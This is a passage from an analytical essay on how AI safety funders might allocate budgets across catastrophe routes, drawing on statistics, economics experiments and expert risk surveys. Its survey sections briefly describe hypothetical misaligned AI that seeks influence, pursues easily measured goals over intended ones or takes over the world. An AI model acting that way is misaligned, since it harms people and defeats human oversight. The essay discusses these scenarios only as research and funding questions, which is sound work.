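The hard part is finding the right factor. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one a year later use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can infer the true spread from the estimates. In the example with five routes, the estimates have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 18. If the funder knows that errors account for 9 of this, the other 9 must come from real differences between the routes. But five estimates are too few to measure variance reliably. About a quarter of the time, their variance would be below 9, and the funder would wrongly conclude that all five routes were equally dangerous.

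A funder can also shrink the gaps between routes too much. Errors that affect every route equally, such as the same forecasters being too gloomy about everything, don't distort the gaps. If half of the error variance were shared, the funder should keep two thirds of each gap instead of half. The funder should also avoid correcting twice for the same problem. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, already multiplies a study's result for deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from one experiment, and titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a correction for the optimizer's curse on top.

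### Acting on old readings

Even an accurate estimate can mislead if it is old. Someone has to run an evaluation or a survey and publish the results, and then the funder has to approve grants and hire people. By the time the new staff start work, the estimate may be two years out of date.

Suppose route A's risk starts at 12 percent and route B's at 10 percent. Each risk rises by one point a year, and spending the full budget on one route cuts its risk by three points a year, for a net fall of two. Each year, the funder gives everything to the route that was worst two years earlier, using the starting values until two years have passed. The table shows the results, along with the worst route's risk if the funder instead used current readings or always split the budget equally.

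| End of year | Route funded on old readings | A (%) | B (%) | Worst route with current readings (%) | Worst route with an equal split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | A | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11.5 |
| 2 | A | 8 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | A | 6 | 13 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 4 | B | 7 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 6 | B | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | B | 10 | 5 | 8 | 8.5 |
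| 8 | B | 11 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

B becomes the worst route in the first year, but the funder keeps working on A for two more years, and B rises to 13 percent, higher than either route was at the start. The funder then stays on B for two years after A has become the worst route again. After eight years, the worst route is at 11 percent, compared with 8 percent under either of the other plans. All three plans do the same amount of work and end with the two risks totaling 14 points, so the difference comes only from where the work went.

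At the end of year 5, allocating effort by old readings leaves the worst route at 9 percent, slightly better than with an equal split, so a reviewer at that point would find nothing wrong. Over all eight years, though, the worst route averages 10.75 percent with old readings, 9.5 with current ones and 9.75 with an equal split. The gap would be wider if each shift of effort also reduced output.

The funder could avoid the problem by bringing the old readings up to date. It knows which route it has funded since they were taken, so it can add a point for each year that has passed and subtract three for each year of full funding. In this example, that gives the current risks exactly. (Experimenters have tested how well people manage this kind of task when feedback is delayed.)

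Old readings still contain useful information, but they don't justify moving the whole budget, so the funder could instead react to them less strongly. Suppose it gives two thirds of the budget to the route that was worst two years ago and a third to the other, or splits the budget equally if they were tied. After eight years, the worst route is at 7.5 percent. This is better than the result of moving the whole budget each year on current readings, and close to the 7 percent a perfect plan would reach.

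### Moving when the effect is uncertain

A funder with accurate, current estimates still has to guess how much a shift in funding will achieve. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) examines this problem for economic policy. The Banque de France explains that Brainard's policymaker wants to bring some quantity to a target but doesn't know how strongly the policy will affect it. The policymaker treats misses on either side as equally bad, and large misses as much worse than small ones.

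For a safety funder, the target could be to make two routes level. Let G be the gap between them, x the number of teams the funder moves to the worse one, and b the number of points by which each team narrows the gap. The funder knows only that b has mean m and standard deviation s. The gap that remains is G − bx, and the average of its square is

E[(G − bx)²] = (G − mx)² + s²x².

The first term is the cost of missing the target on average. The second is the cost of an unpredictable result, and it grows with the size of the move. The sum is smallest when

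x = (G/m) × 1 / [1 + (s/m)²].

If the funder were certain of the effect, it would move G/m teams. If the standard deviation of the effect is half its mean, the second factor is 1/1.25, so the best move is 80 percent of G/m. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the best move is half of G/m.

Suppose the gap is 10 points and every team narrows it by the same amount, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 points. Ten teams would narrow the gap by 5 or 15 points, missing by 5 either way, so the average squared miss is 25. Eight teams would narrow it by 4 or 12 points, missing by 6 or 2, so the average squared miss is 20. Eight teams fall short by 2 points on average, but they overshoot by at most 2 points rather than 5.

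Brainard's squared penalty doesn't quite fit the strict weakest-link structure. If moving effort between two routes leaves the sum of their risks unchanged, as in the delay example, any remaining gap between the two risks raises overall risk by half the gap, so the penalty is proportional to the miss rather than to its square. With a normally distributed effect, the answer hardly changes, and the best move is 81 percent as large as it would be under certainty. There is less reason to hold back if the extra effort comes from new money instead of from the other route, because overshooting then wastes money but doesn't increase the other risk.

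The rule applies only to uncertainty about what the action will do. The Banque de France notes that Brainard's argument does not cover uncertainty about the state of the economy, which for a safety funder corresponds to uncertainty about the present risks. That uncertainty calls for shrinkage, and the two corrections can apply together. An estimated gap of 4 points might shrink to 2, and the funder would then plan to close 1.6 of them. A funder who made neither correction would try to close all 4 points, two and a half times as much.

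*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from Australia's central bank, quotes the economist Alan Blinder's version of the rule, which is to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". Doing less does little harm if the funder can soon act again. If the funder closes 80 percent of the remaining gap each round, on average 20 percent of the original gap is left after one round and 4 percent after two. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the argument to repeated decisions and finds that gradual adjustment is the best policy in general.

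### When caution is the larger mistake

Shrinkage and caution do the most harm when a route's risk really jumps. Suppose a new AI model helps so much more with weapons that the risk from that route rises from 10 to 22 percent, and a new reading correctly puts it at 22. A funder with a shrinkage factor of one half would treat it as 16. If the funder starts from its own last figure each year and moves halfway to the new reading, its estimate rises to 19 in the second year and 20.5 in the third, which is still 1.5 points too low after three accurate readings.

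The average towards which the funder shrinks estimates can also be out of date. If it comes from studies of older, weaker models, shrinkage will pull every new estimate towards what was true of those models. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior (what the analyst believed before seeing the data), and arguably more so when the analyst has selected the highest results. Their method reduces this sensitivity by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor.

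Economists also object to Brainard's rule. The Banque de France describes a paper by Dupraz and colleagues (2023) in which firms expect a cautious central bank to let inflation run above target, so they raise their prices further. In the extreme case, the bank has to act as strongly as if it had not been cautious, and inflation is further from its target. The same could happen to an AI regulator if companies took more risks because they expected a weak response, but this seems less relevant to a foundation that funds research. Söderström (2002) found that a central bank should act more aggressively if it is unsure how long inflation shocks last, and Giannoni (2002) found that aggressive action gives the best result in the worst case. A funder who fears that a rise in risk may last, or who worries most about the worst case, could also have reason to react more strongly.

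The harm from moving too slowly can be compared directly with the harm from moving too quickly. Suppose a funder splits the budget equally between two routes, A and B, both at 10 percent, with the same growth and budget as in the delay example. A report then suggests that B has jumped to 19 percent, and the funder will learn in a year whether it has.

- If the funder moves everything to B and the report is wrong, the worst route is 1.5 points higher than it should be after one year. The funder then gives A the whole budget for a year, which makes up the lost ground.
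- If the funder waits and the report is right, the worst route is 1.5 points higher than it should be for three years in a row, because B has further to fall.

Waiting when the jump is real therefore does three times as much harm as moving on a false alarm, so the funder should move at once if the chance that the jump is real is above one in four. With switching costs, a false alarm would do more harm and the threshold would be higher, but a funder who demanded near certainty would still wait too long.

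### Telling a real change from noise

A surprising estimate deserves more trust when such estimates are usually accurate and when risks often jump. Suppose a route's risk has been 10 percent, and a jump would raise it to 19 percent. A new estimate puts it at 16 percent. The table shows the chance that the risk has really jumped, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Error in the reading | Jumps happen in 5% of years | Jumps happen in 20% of years |
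|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 19% | 53% |
| 1.5 points | 96% | 99% |

The same reading should leave one funder fairly sceptical and another almost certain. At the one-in-four threshold, only the funder in the top left cell should wait. For that funder, a second independent reading of 16 would raise the chance to 51 percent, and a third would raise it to 83 percent.

People often fail to make this distinction. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, showed 40 people a series of red and blue balls that a computer drew from a mostly red bin. At some point, the computer might switch to a mostly blue bin. The participants knew how different the bins were and how likely a switch was, and after each ball they gave the probability that the switch had happened. They paid too much attention to the balls and too little to those two facts. When the bins were very different and switches were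 common, a blue ball should have raised their estimates by about 23 percentage points, but it raised them by only 12. They reacted too little in 11 of the 12 conditions and too much in the other. But Massey and Wu's main finding is that, across conditions, overreaction is most likely when signals are noisy and change is rare, and underreaction is most likely when signals are precise and change is common.

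Massey and Wu illustrate the two errors with companies, though they caution against reading much into such examples. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers move towards making chips with X-rays and shifted significant resources to the method, but the industry never adopted it. Schwinn, the leading American bicycle maker, dismissed mountain bikes as a fad in the late 1970s, then lost its dominance and later went bankrupt.

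If the same pattern holds for AI safety, funders would be most likely to overreact to estimates for routes such as gradual disempowerment, where change is probably slow and the evidence is poor. They would be most likely to underreact to good tests of dangerous capabilities, because those capabilities can change with each new model. Large organisations may also react more slowly than individuals, because they set budgets once a year and make grants that last several years. Finding out whether AI safety funders have moved too slowly would require checking their spending records.

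A new estimate is probably the best check on a surprising one. If a route ranked first partly by luck, that luck won't carry over to a new estimate with independent errors. In the example with five routes, a second estimate of the top route would average 12.5 percent, not 14.9. With two independent estimates the funder could keep two thirds of any difference from the average, and with four it could keep four fifths. The second team needs to use different methods and data, and preferably should not know the first result, because forecasters who read each other's work can repeat each other's mistakes.

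For capability tests, evaluators can also run the new test on last year's models. If the old models now score higher too, the rise comes from the new test rather than from greater danger. A funder tracking gradual disempowerment can't measure last year's world again, so they would have to keep the same indicators from year to year.

If a change in the estimate is real, its cause should also affect other measurements. For example, if models have become more helpful to would-be weapon makers, then tests of laboratory planning, trials with human novices and attempts by hired testers to get past the safeguards should all show this. If only one figure has changed and nobody can explain why, error is the more likely explanation. Knowing the cause also helps to distinguish a lasting change, such as a new capability in a model that anyone can download, from a temporary one, such as a flaw in safeguards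 that a developer may fix within weeks.

Funders can avoid singling out the most alarming result by deciding in advance which results would lead them to move funding, and how much. They should also record each alarm and whether later evidence confirmed it. With enough records, they could estimate how often an alarming result reflects a real jump in risk, rather than rely on the rate assumed in the table.

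## What laboratory experiments show about how people allocate

People facing an allocation problem may not choose the allocation that is best in a model of it. Massey and Wu's participants often misjudged whether a change had happened, but they only had to state probabilities. In other experiments, people had to commit resources, either to defend several targets at once or to manage a stock when every order took weeks to arrive.

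### Defending a weakest-link network

In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) paired 96 Purdue University undergraduates as attackers and defenders of four identical targets. The attacker won by taking at least one target, and the defender won by holding all four. A successful defence was worth 200 tokens and a successful attack 40 or 80. In each round, both players decided at the same time how many tokens to put on each target, and they lost those tokens whether or not they won. Each student played 40 rounds, half in each role, and earned $25 on average, including a $20 participation fee.

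For half the students, a player's chance of winning a target equalled that player's share of the tokens on it. For the other half, whoever put more tokens on a target won it. Kovenock and colleagues worked out what both players would do in equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

Under the first rule, the attacker should put a little on every target. If the defender puts 16 tokens on each of the four, an attacker who puts 12 tokens on one target wins it 43 percent of the time, while one who puts 3 on each has a 50 percent chance of winning at least one. Under the second rule, the attacker should attack one target at most, because the defender can vary the amounts so that a second attack isn't worth the tokens it would take. The defender should cover all four targets under both rules, except that when the attacker's prize is 80, the defender should sometimes protect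 none of them, as Böhme and Moore's very uncertain defender does.

| How a player wins a target | Attacker's prize | Defenders covering all four: predicted (%) | Observed (%) | Attackers hitting one or none: predicted (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share of tokens | 40 | 100 | 92 | 0 | 54 |
| By share of tokens | 80 | 83 | 84 | 0 | 51 |
| By having more tokens | 40 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 89 |
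| By having more tokens | 80 | 62.5 | 62 | 100 | 81 |

Defenders came close to the predictions about which targets to cover, protecting either all four or none over 90 percent of the time. But they usually spent more than predicted. Under the first rule, they spent 20 percent more on each target than predicted when the attacker's prize was 40, and 47 percent more when it was 80. With the prize at 80, they lost an average of 14 tokens a round, although they would have lost nothing by giving up every time. Under the second rule, they overspent by 22 percent when the prize was 40 and 1 percent when it was 80.

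Attackers tended to concentrate on one target even when spreading was the better plan. Kovenock and colleagues think this came naturally to the students playing attacker because one success was enough to win. They estimated how much the attackers lost by this by matching their choices against randomly chosen defenders. Under the first rule, with a prize of 40, hitting one target earned 3.8 tokens a round and hitting all four earned 6.7. Those figures leave out the biggest overspenders, and including them almost removes the difference.

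This behaviour partly matches the attacker models, in which attackers also put everything into a single weak point. But the experiment doesn't test whether attackers can find the weak point, because the targets were identical and nobody saw the defences before attacking. The identical targets also meant that defenders didn't have to work out which one was worst. A funder who knew that every route had to stay closed would still face the harder problem of working out which route is worst.

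### Equal division as a habit

Naive diversification means dividing resources equally among the listed options, regardless of what each is worth. In the weakest-link game, this habit would lead a defender to cover all four targets, which is usually right. The defenders' success therefore doesn't show that they understood the weakest-link structure.

The attackers provide a better test because the two rules call for opposite behaviour. Under the first rule, attackers should have covered all four targets, but they failed to do so in 76 percent of rounds when the prize was 40 and 68 percent when it was 80. Under the second rule, they should never have spread their tokens over two or more targets, but they did so in 11 and 19 percent of rounds, respectively. Attackers in this experiment therefore chose too few targets more often than too many. The goal may have mattered more than any general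 preference for equal division, since defenders needed every target and attackers needed only one.

A related habit is probability matching, which means dividing resources in proportion to the odds. In the two-route example, where the odds are 60 to 40, a matching funder would split the budget 60 to 40 instead of 70 to 30. This would raise expected risk by only 0.1 points. Someone who saw only the split could hardly tell whether the funder had matched the odds or calculated the marginal values.

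Matching and equal division do more harm when the odds are lopsided. If A has a 90 percent chance of being the worst route, the funder should put the whole budget on A, which leaves an expected risk of 17.2 percent. Matching leaves 18.3 percent and equal division leaves 24.3 percent. An experiment on these habits would therefore need options that differ clearly in value, unlike Kovenock and colleagues' four targets.

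### Delay and the beer game

The beer distribution game tests how people adjust when their decisions take time to have an effect. Sterman (1987) analysed it in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player fills orders from the next link down and orders more beer from the next link up. Beer takes at least four weeks to arrive, or three for the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each player pays 50 cents a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case they owe but can't deliver.

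Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not discuss their plans. Sterman's 44 players were business executives and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school. They each bet $1, and the team with the lowest costs won the pot.

This one small rise in demand set off large swings in orders. Retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week, and factories' orders at 32. Players ran short of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much when the orders arrived. The cycle lasted about 21 weeks. The average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204.

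The benchmark is the lowest cost that Sterman could reach by simulating the game with a simple ordering rule. A better rule might cost less, but he chose this rule's settings to suit this game, with hindsight the players didn't have. Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games because the others contained bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so the average player probably did a little worse than these figures suggest.

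The same rule describes how people actually played:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × orders on the way).

Here α is the share of the shortfall that a player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of orders on the way that the player takes into account. The best value for both was 1, but the averages were 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β. One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0, so the player ordered about two thirds of the shortfall three weeks in a row, ignoring the orders already on the way. That factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and it later had 69 cases in stock. Another factory player fully counted the beer on the way, and that player's orders varied less than those of the distributor the factory supplied.

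A safety funder could make the same mistake with teams. Suppose work on AI-aided weapons needs 12 more teams, and a new team takes three years to set up. A funder who counted only working teams would see the same shortage for three years, approve 12 teams each year, and end up with 36. With the average player's settings, the funder would approve only about 12.5 teams over eight years. A single decision maker who partly ignores what is on the way may therefore be slow rather than unstable. Much of the trouble in the beer game seems to arise because each player in the chain reacts to orders that the previous player has already exaggerated.

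When Sterman asked players after the game to sketch customer demand, most drew a large rise followed by a fall. Most blamed the customers for the swings, and few suspected that their own decisions had caused them. Likewise, if a funder shifted too much toward weapons and takeover became the worst route again, the funder might conclude that the world had changed. Records of what the funder moved, and when, would help correct that impression.

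### Whether better information stops the swings

Players may have overordered partly because they didn't know how demand was distributed, so later experimenters disclosed the distribution. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told 44 undergraduates that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. The students received $5 plus up to $20, depending on their team's costs. In theory, each player should pass on the orders that come in, so orders should vary no more at the factory than at the retailer.

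Orders became more variable at 82 percent of the steps up the supply chain. The variance of factory orders was about 5.4 times that of retail orders, compared with 5.5 in Sterman's games. All 44 students gave less weight to beer on the way than to beer in stock. When a second group could also see everyone's stock, variability still increased at 69 percent of the steps, and 42 of the 44 players still gave too little weight to beer on the way.

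A larger replication only partly supports the finding that seeing everyone's stock helps. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, compared groups with and without this information at two universities. With the information, the median variance of orders was 17.6 instead of 20.5 among 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, and 19.8 instead of 30.9 among 224 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Only the Wisconsin difference was statistically significant. Croson and Donohue (2022), in *Response to Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, suggest that physical presence may explain the different results, because some of the Texas students played from home and may have been less sure what their teammates knew. The replication tests only the effect of sharing information, so it provides little evidence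 about Sterman's tenfold cost ratio.

Croson, Donohue and colleagues tested an even simpler version in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*. They announced that demand would be 4 cases every week and started the chain in balance. Everyone could have ordered 4 cases throughout, but orders still swung up and down. The swings became smaller when the experimenters told everyone the best policy, and also when computers following that policy played the other three roles. Most players still gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

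Extra stock at the start also reduced the swings and costs, because it protected each player from the others' mistakes. The nearest equivalent for safety funders might be a reserve of money or staff that could cover a gap until other funders' plans became clear.

### How funders differ from the players

AI safety funders may make the same errors even though they have much more at stake than a student playing for $25. Sterman cites experiments in which larger rewards didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Experience may help a little. Croson and Donohue also ran their game with 20 logistics professionals, many of whom already knew it. Orders became more variable at 75 percent of the steps, compared with 82 percent for the students. The comparison is rough because the professionals were unpaid volunteers, and their logistics experience is different from experience in judging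 catastrophic risks.

Feedback is probably the most important difference. After each round of the weakest-link game, students saw both players' choices and who had won. They learned to spend less, and the defenders' allocations fell by about 5 or 6 tokens per target between the first round and the last. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe gets no such series of results, so they may act more like a student in the first round than one who has practised.

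Funders have more time than players of the beer game, which lasts about 90 minutes. A foundation can spend months on a decision and keep a list of the grants it has approved. Sterman doesn't think real managers forget their own orders. He suspects that trouble arises in real markets when many competitors have orders on the way and none knows the total. Safety funders could have this problem if they don't share their plans. If three funders each saw the same shortage of 12 teams and each set out to fill it, they would also produce 36 teams.

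The experiments make it plausible that funders make some of the same mistakes, especially neglecting work that has started but not yet produced results. They don't show how often funders do this, and the tenfold cost ratio depends too much on the rules of the beer game to serve as an estimate for AI safety.

### Language models as players

Researchers have recently begun using language models as players in the beer game. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a version of Croson and Donohue's experiment in which models play all four roles. Players can see everyone's stock in 11 of the 22 groups. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) varies the players' attitude to risk and the information they share, and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) combines players who reason at different levels. Experimenters can control these features much more easily in models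 than in people. But the models may have learned about the beer game from their training text, so their choices may not show how people would behave in an unfamiliar task.

The models' own behaviour matters if funders use them to help allocate money. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that a model's orders can differ between runs even when demand and the state of the supply chain are the same. A funder could check for this by giving a model the same evidence many times and comparing the allocations. If the allocations varied widely, moving staff because of a single run would be another way to overcorrect.

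## What expert surveys say about which route is worst

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a funder has little data on which route is worst and will probably ask experts. In the largest recent survey comparing AI risks, experts rated several about equally dangerous. But the survey's categories don't match the routes well, and the experts weren't asked how likely each risk was to be the worst.

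### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

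The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. Twenty points on the top level meant a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy, in one of eight other areas.

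The experts made these estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. With business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

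The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for seven of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapon design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| Risk | Business as usual (%) | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 16.9–26.4 | 12 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 15.1–27.5 | 12 |
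| Power centralisation | 18.0 | 12.1–24.8 | 11 |
| Environmental harm | 17 | – | 12 |
| AI misalignment | about 17 | – | 9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 | 12.0–21.6 | 7 |
| False information | 12.8 | 8.9–18.1 | 7 |

The figures of 17 percent for environmental harm and 7 percent for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. That article misstates another of the study's rankings, so both figures deserve some caution. The other figures come from Saeri and colleagues.

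### How close the leading risks are

Dangerous capabilities lead weapons and cyberattacks by half a point, but the interval around each estimate is about ten points wide. If the errors in the two averages are independent, there is about a 55 percent chance that a much larger panel of similar experts would also put dangerous capabilities ahead. Even the interval for false information, which is nearly nine points behind, overlaps with the interval for dangerous capabilities.

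The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from asking this panel rather than another like it. They don't account for errors the experts share or show how far individual experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

The leading risks are even closer on average severity, which runs from 1 to 5 and counts all five levels of harm. The top three all score 3.49, power centralisation scores 3.47 and false information scores 3.44. Shrinking the estimates to allow for noise would narrow the gaps further. Under the marginal-value rule, a funder relying on these estimates alone would have little reason to favour one of the leading risks over the others, unless progress on it was easier.

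A Delphi study can also show whether experts change their minds when they see each other's reasons. Saeri and colleagues report the final estimates but not the averages from earlier rounds, which would show how far the panel moved. Most of the experts' written comments concern who is vulnerable or responsible rather than how likely a catastrophe is. In these comments, one expert raised a rating for governments and regulators "after further reflection", while another wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The later rounds began with each expert's previous answers filled in, which probably discouraged changes. Stable answers would therefore have been weak evidence that the experts had settled views.

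### Whether mitigations change the order

The study's two headline lists rank risks by different measures, so the differences between them may not show that mitigations change the order. The first list gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, including competitive dynamics (the race between developers or states) and false information. The second gives the five risks whose chance of catastrophe stays above 10 percent with mitigations, and it replaces those two with environmental harm and with inequality and unemployment. Environmental harm was already level with competitive dynamics on chance of catastrophe before any mitigations.

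On that measure, dangerous capabilities, along with weapons and cyberattacks, have the highest figures in both scenarios. The larger change is in the other risks, which catch up with them. Environmental harm starts about 4 points behind and draws level at 12 percent, while power centralisation and inequality are only a point lower, at 11 percent. This resembles the case where the worst route is known, and work on it brings it down to the level of the next worst.

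Competitive dynamics and environmental harm both start at about 17 percent, but mitigations lower the first by roughly 10 points and the second by roughly 5. Saeri and colleagues point out that large risks may fall more because they start higher, but that can't explain a difference between two risks that start at the same level. The experts may think that reasonable efforts would do more to restrain an AI race than to limit the damage from data centres and hardware. But different groups rated the two risks, and only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, so the difference could also come from who answered.

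These estimates are only indirect evidence on whether the worst route changes as work succeeds. The experts were predicting the effect of mitigations, which were described so briefly that they probably had different policies in mind. The scenario also applies some effort to every risk, whereas a funder who concentrated on the worst risk could make it smaller than the others much sooner. The estimates do suggest that a funder should expect near ties to continue, rather than one risk becoming clearly worse than the rest.

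### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe is broad enough to affect the ranking. MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that ran the study, asked experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several types of harm. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone.

One expert doubted that any amount of money could keep losses from AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. The same expert misstated the threshold for catastrophe as $20 billion instead of $100 billion, so the panel may not have applied the scale consistently. A funder who mainly wants to prevent mass deaths shouldn't treat 12 percent for environmental harm as equal to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks.

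Stricter definitions produce much lower estimates. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The highest estimate in the Delphi study is over 60 times the top of that range. Some of the gap may come from who was asked, because subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

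It is also unclear how much of the estimated risk AI would add. When Slattery (2026), one of the study's researchers, announced the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a commenter asked how much higher the estimates would be if they covered every source of risk, not just AI. If they would not be much higher, AI may just have become associated with dangers that already existed. A funder needs to know how much risk AI safety work could remove, which could be less than these estimates suggest.

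### Overlapping risks and selected experts

The two leading risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Other categories are conditions that make catastrophes more likely rather than routes to them. For instance, competitive dynamics and governance failure could contribute to a takeover by misaligned AI.

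If the 18 risks with probabilities of 10 percent or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 percent. If they overlapped completely, as the strict weakest-link structure assumes, the chance would be 21.5 percent, the probability of the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high, because the outcomes are probably correlated.

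The categories correspond only loosely to the five routes:

- Takeover by misaligned AI comes under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities.
- AI-aided weapons share a category with cyberattacks, most of which would kill nobody.
- Seizure of power is part of power centralisation, which also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.
- Gradual disempowerment is probably closest to "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people becoming mentally weaker by relying on AI.
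- Accidental military escalation has no category of its own.

Even a perfectly accurate ranking of the 24 risks would therefore not show which of the five routes is worst.

The experts also estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of people behind each average ranges from 34 to 163. People who specialise in a danger may do so because they think it is large, or may come to think so after years of studying it. If this tendency is equally strong in every group, it raises all the estimates without changing their order, but the order could change if, for example, weapons specialists are gloomier than economists.

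The panel was partly self-selected. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. About 79 percent of the experts were from Europe or North America, and nine worked at leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

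### An earlier survey of AI safety researchers

An earlier survey, carried out in August 2020 and published in 2021, was narrower. It went to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, of whom 75 replied. They were to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been the cause:

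- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many AI systems that training has accidentally led to seek influence cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure rather than the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI contributes to a war that causes the catastrophe.
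- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median share was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the first five, and 20 percent for "other". But the first three all involve AI systems with the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them 50 percent in total. Takeover by misaligned AI can therefore look like one of several similar-sized risks or like half of the total risk, depending on how finely the survey divides it.

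About 69 percent of respondents said they gave the first scenario a lower probability than they had in their first year in the field. They may have come to think it less plausible, or decided that some other catastrophe would probably happen first. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI systems have changed so much since 2020.

### A field that is unsure and a field that is divided

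Similar average shares can come from researchers who are all unsure, or from researchers who are confident about different scenarios. Suppose researchers are asked which of two routes, A or B, is worst. They might all give each route a 50 percent chance, or half might be 95 percent sure that it is A and the other half 95 percent sure that it is B. The average is 50 percent in both cases, and a funder who trusts everyone equally would split the budget the same way in both.

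The two fields would react differently to new evidence. Suppose a study produces a result that is twice as likely if B is the worst route. Everyone in the unsure field should then raise their probability for B from 50 to 67 percent. In the divided field, the people who favoured A should go from 5 to about 10 percent, and those who favoured B from 95 to about 97, so the average rises only to about 53 percent.

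A funder who began at 50 percent because the experts were split should still move to 67 percent, since the new result is equally informative whether experts are divided or unsure. A funder who repeated the survey and used the new average would react too little. In the divided field, it is also worth asking why the two groups disagree and whose past predictions were more accurate, because one group may already have good evidence. In the unsure field, there is less to gain from debate and more from new research.

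The 2020 respondents were unsure and divided. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents' estimates differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. That average would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

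Some 96 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario a share of 10 percent or less. This is weak evidence of strong disagreement, because it would count someone who gave one option 10 percent and the other five 18 percent each, which is close to an equal split. Stronger evidence is that 64 percent gave 10 percent or less to at least three options, because their remaining options had to average 23 percent or more.

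### Why a scenario's share is not its chance of being worst

Each of these shares is the probability that a given scenario is the cause if a catastrophe happens. The marginal-value rule requires each route's chance of being the worst. A funder can't substitute the shares for those chances, because even a scenario that is certainly not the worst can have a large share.

Suppose everyone knows that three routes carry risks of 12, 10 and 8 percent, and that at most one catastrophe can happen. If one happens, the probability that it came by the first route is 12/30, or 40 percent. The other two routes have shares of 33 and 27 percent. But the first route has a 100 percent chance of being the worst, because its risk is known to be the highest. Under the strict structure, a funder should start with the first route alone, but a funder who treated the shares as chances of being worst would spread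 the budget.

The two measures can also rank the routes differently. In the earlier example, route A's risk was known to be 25 percent and route B's averaged about 30 percent. If catastrophes by the two routes never coincided, B's share of the total risk would be about 54 percent, yet A had a 55 percent chance of being the worst route.
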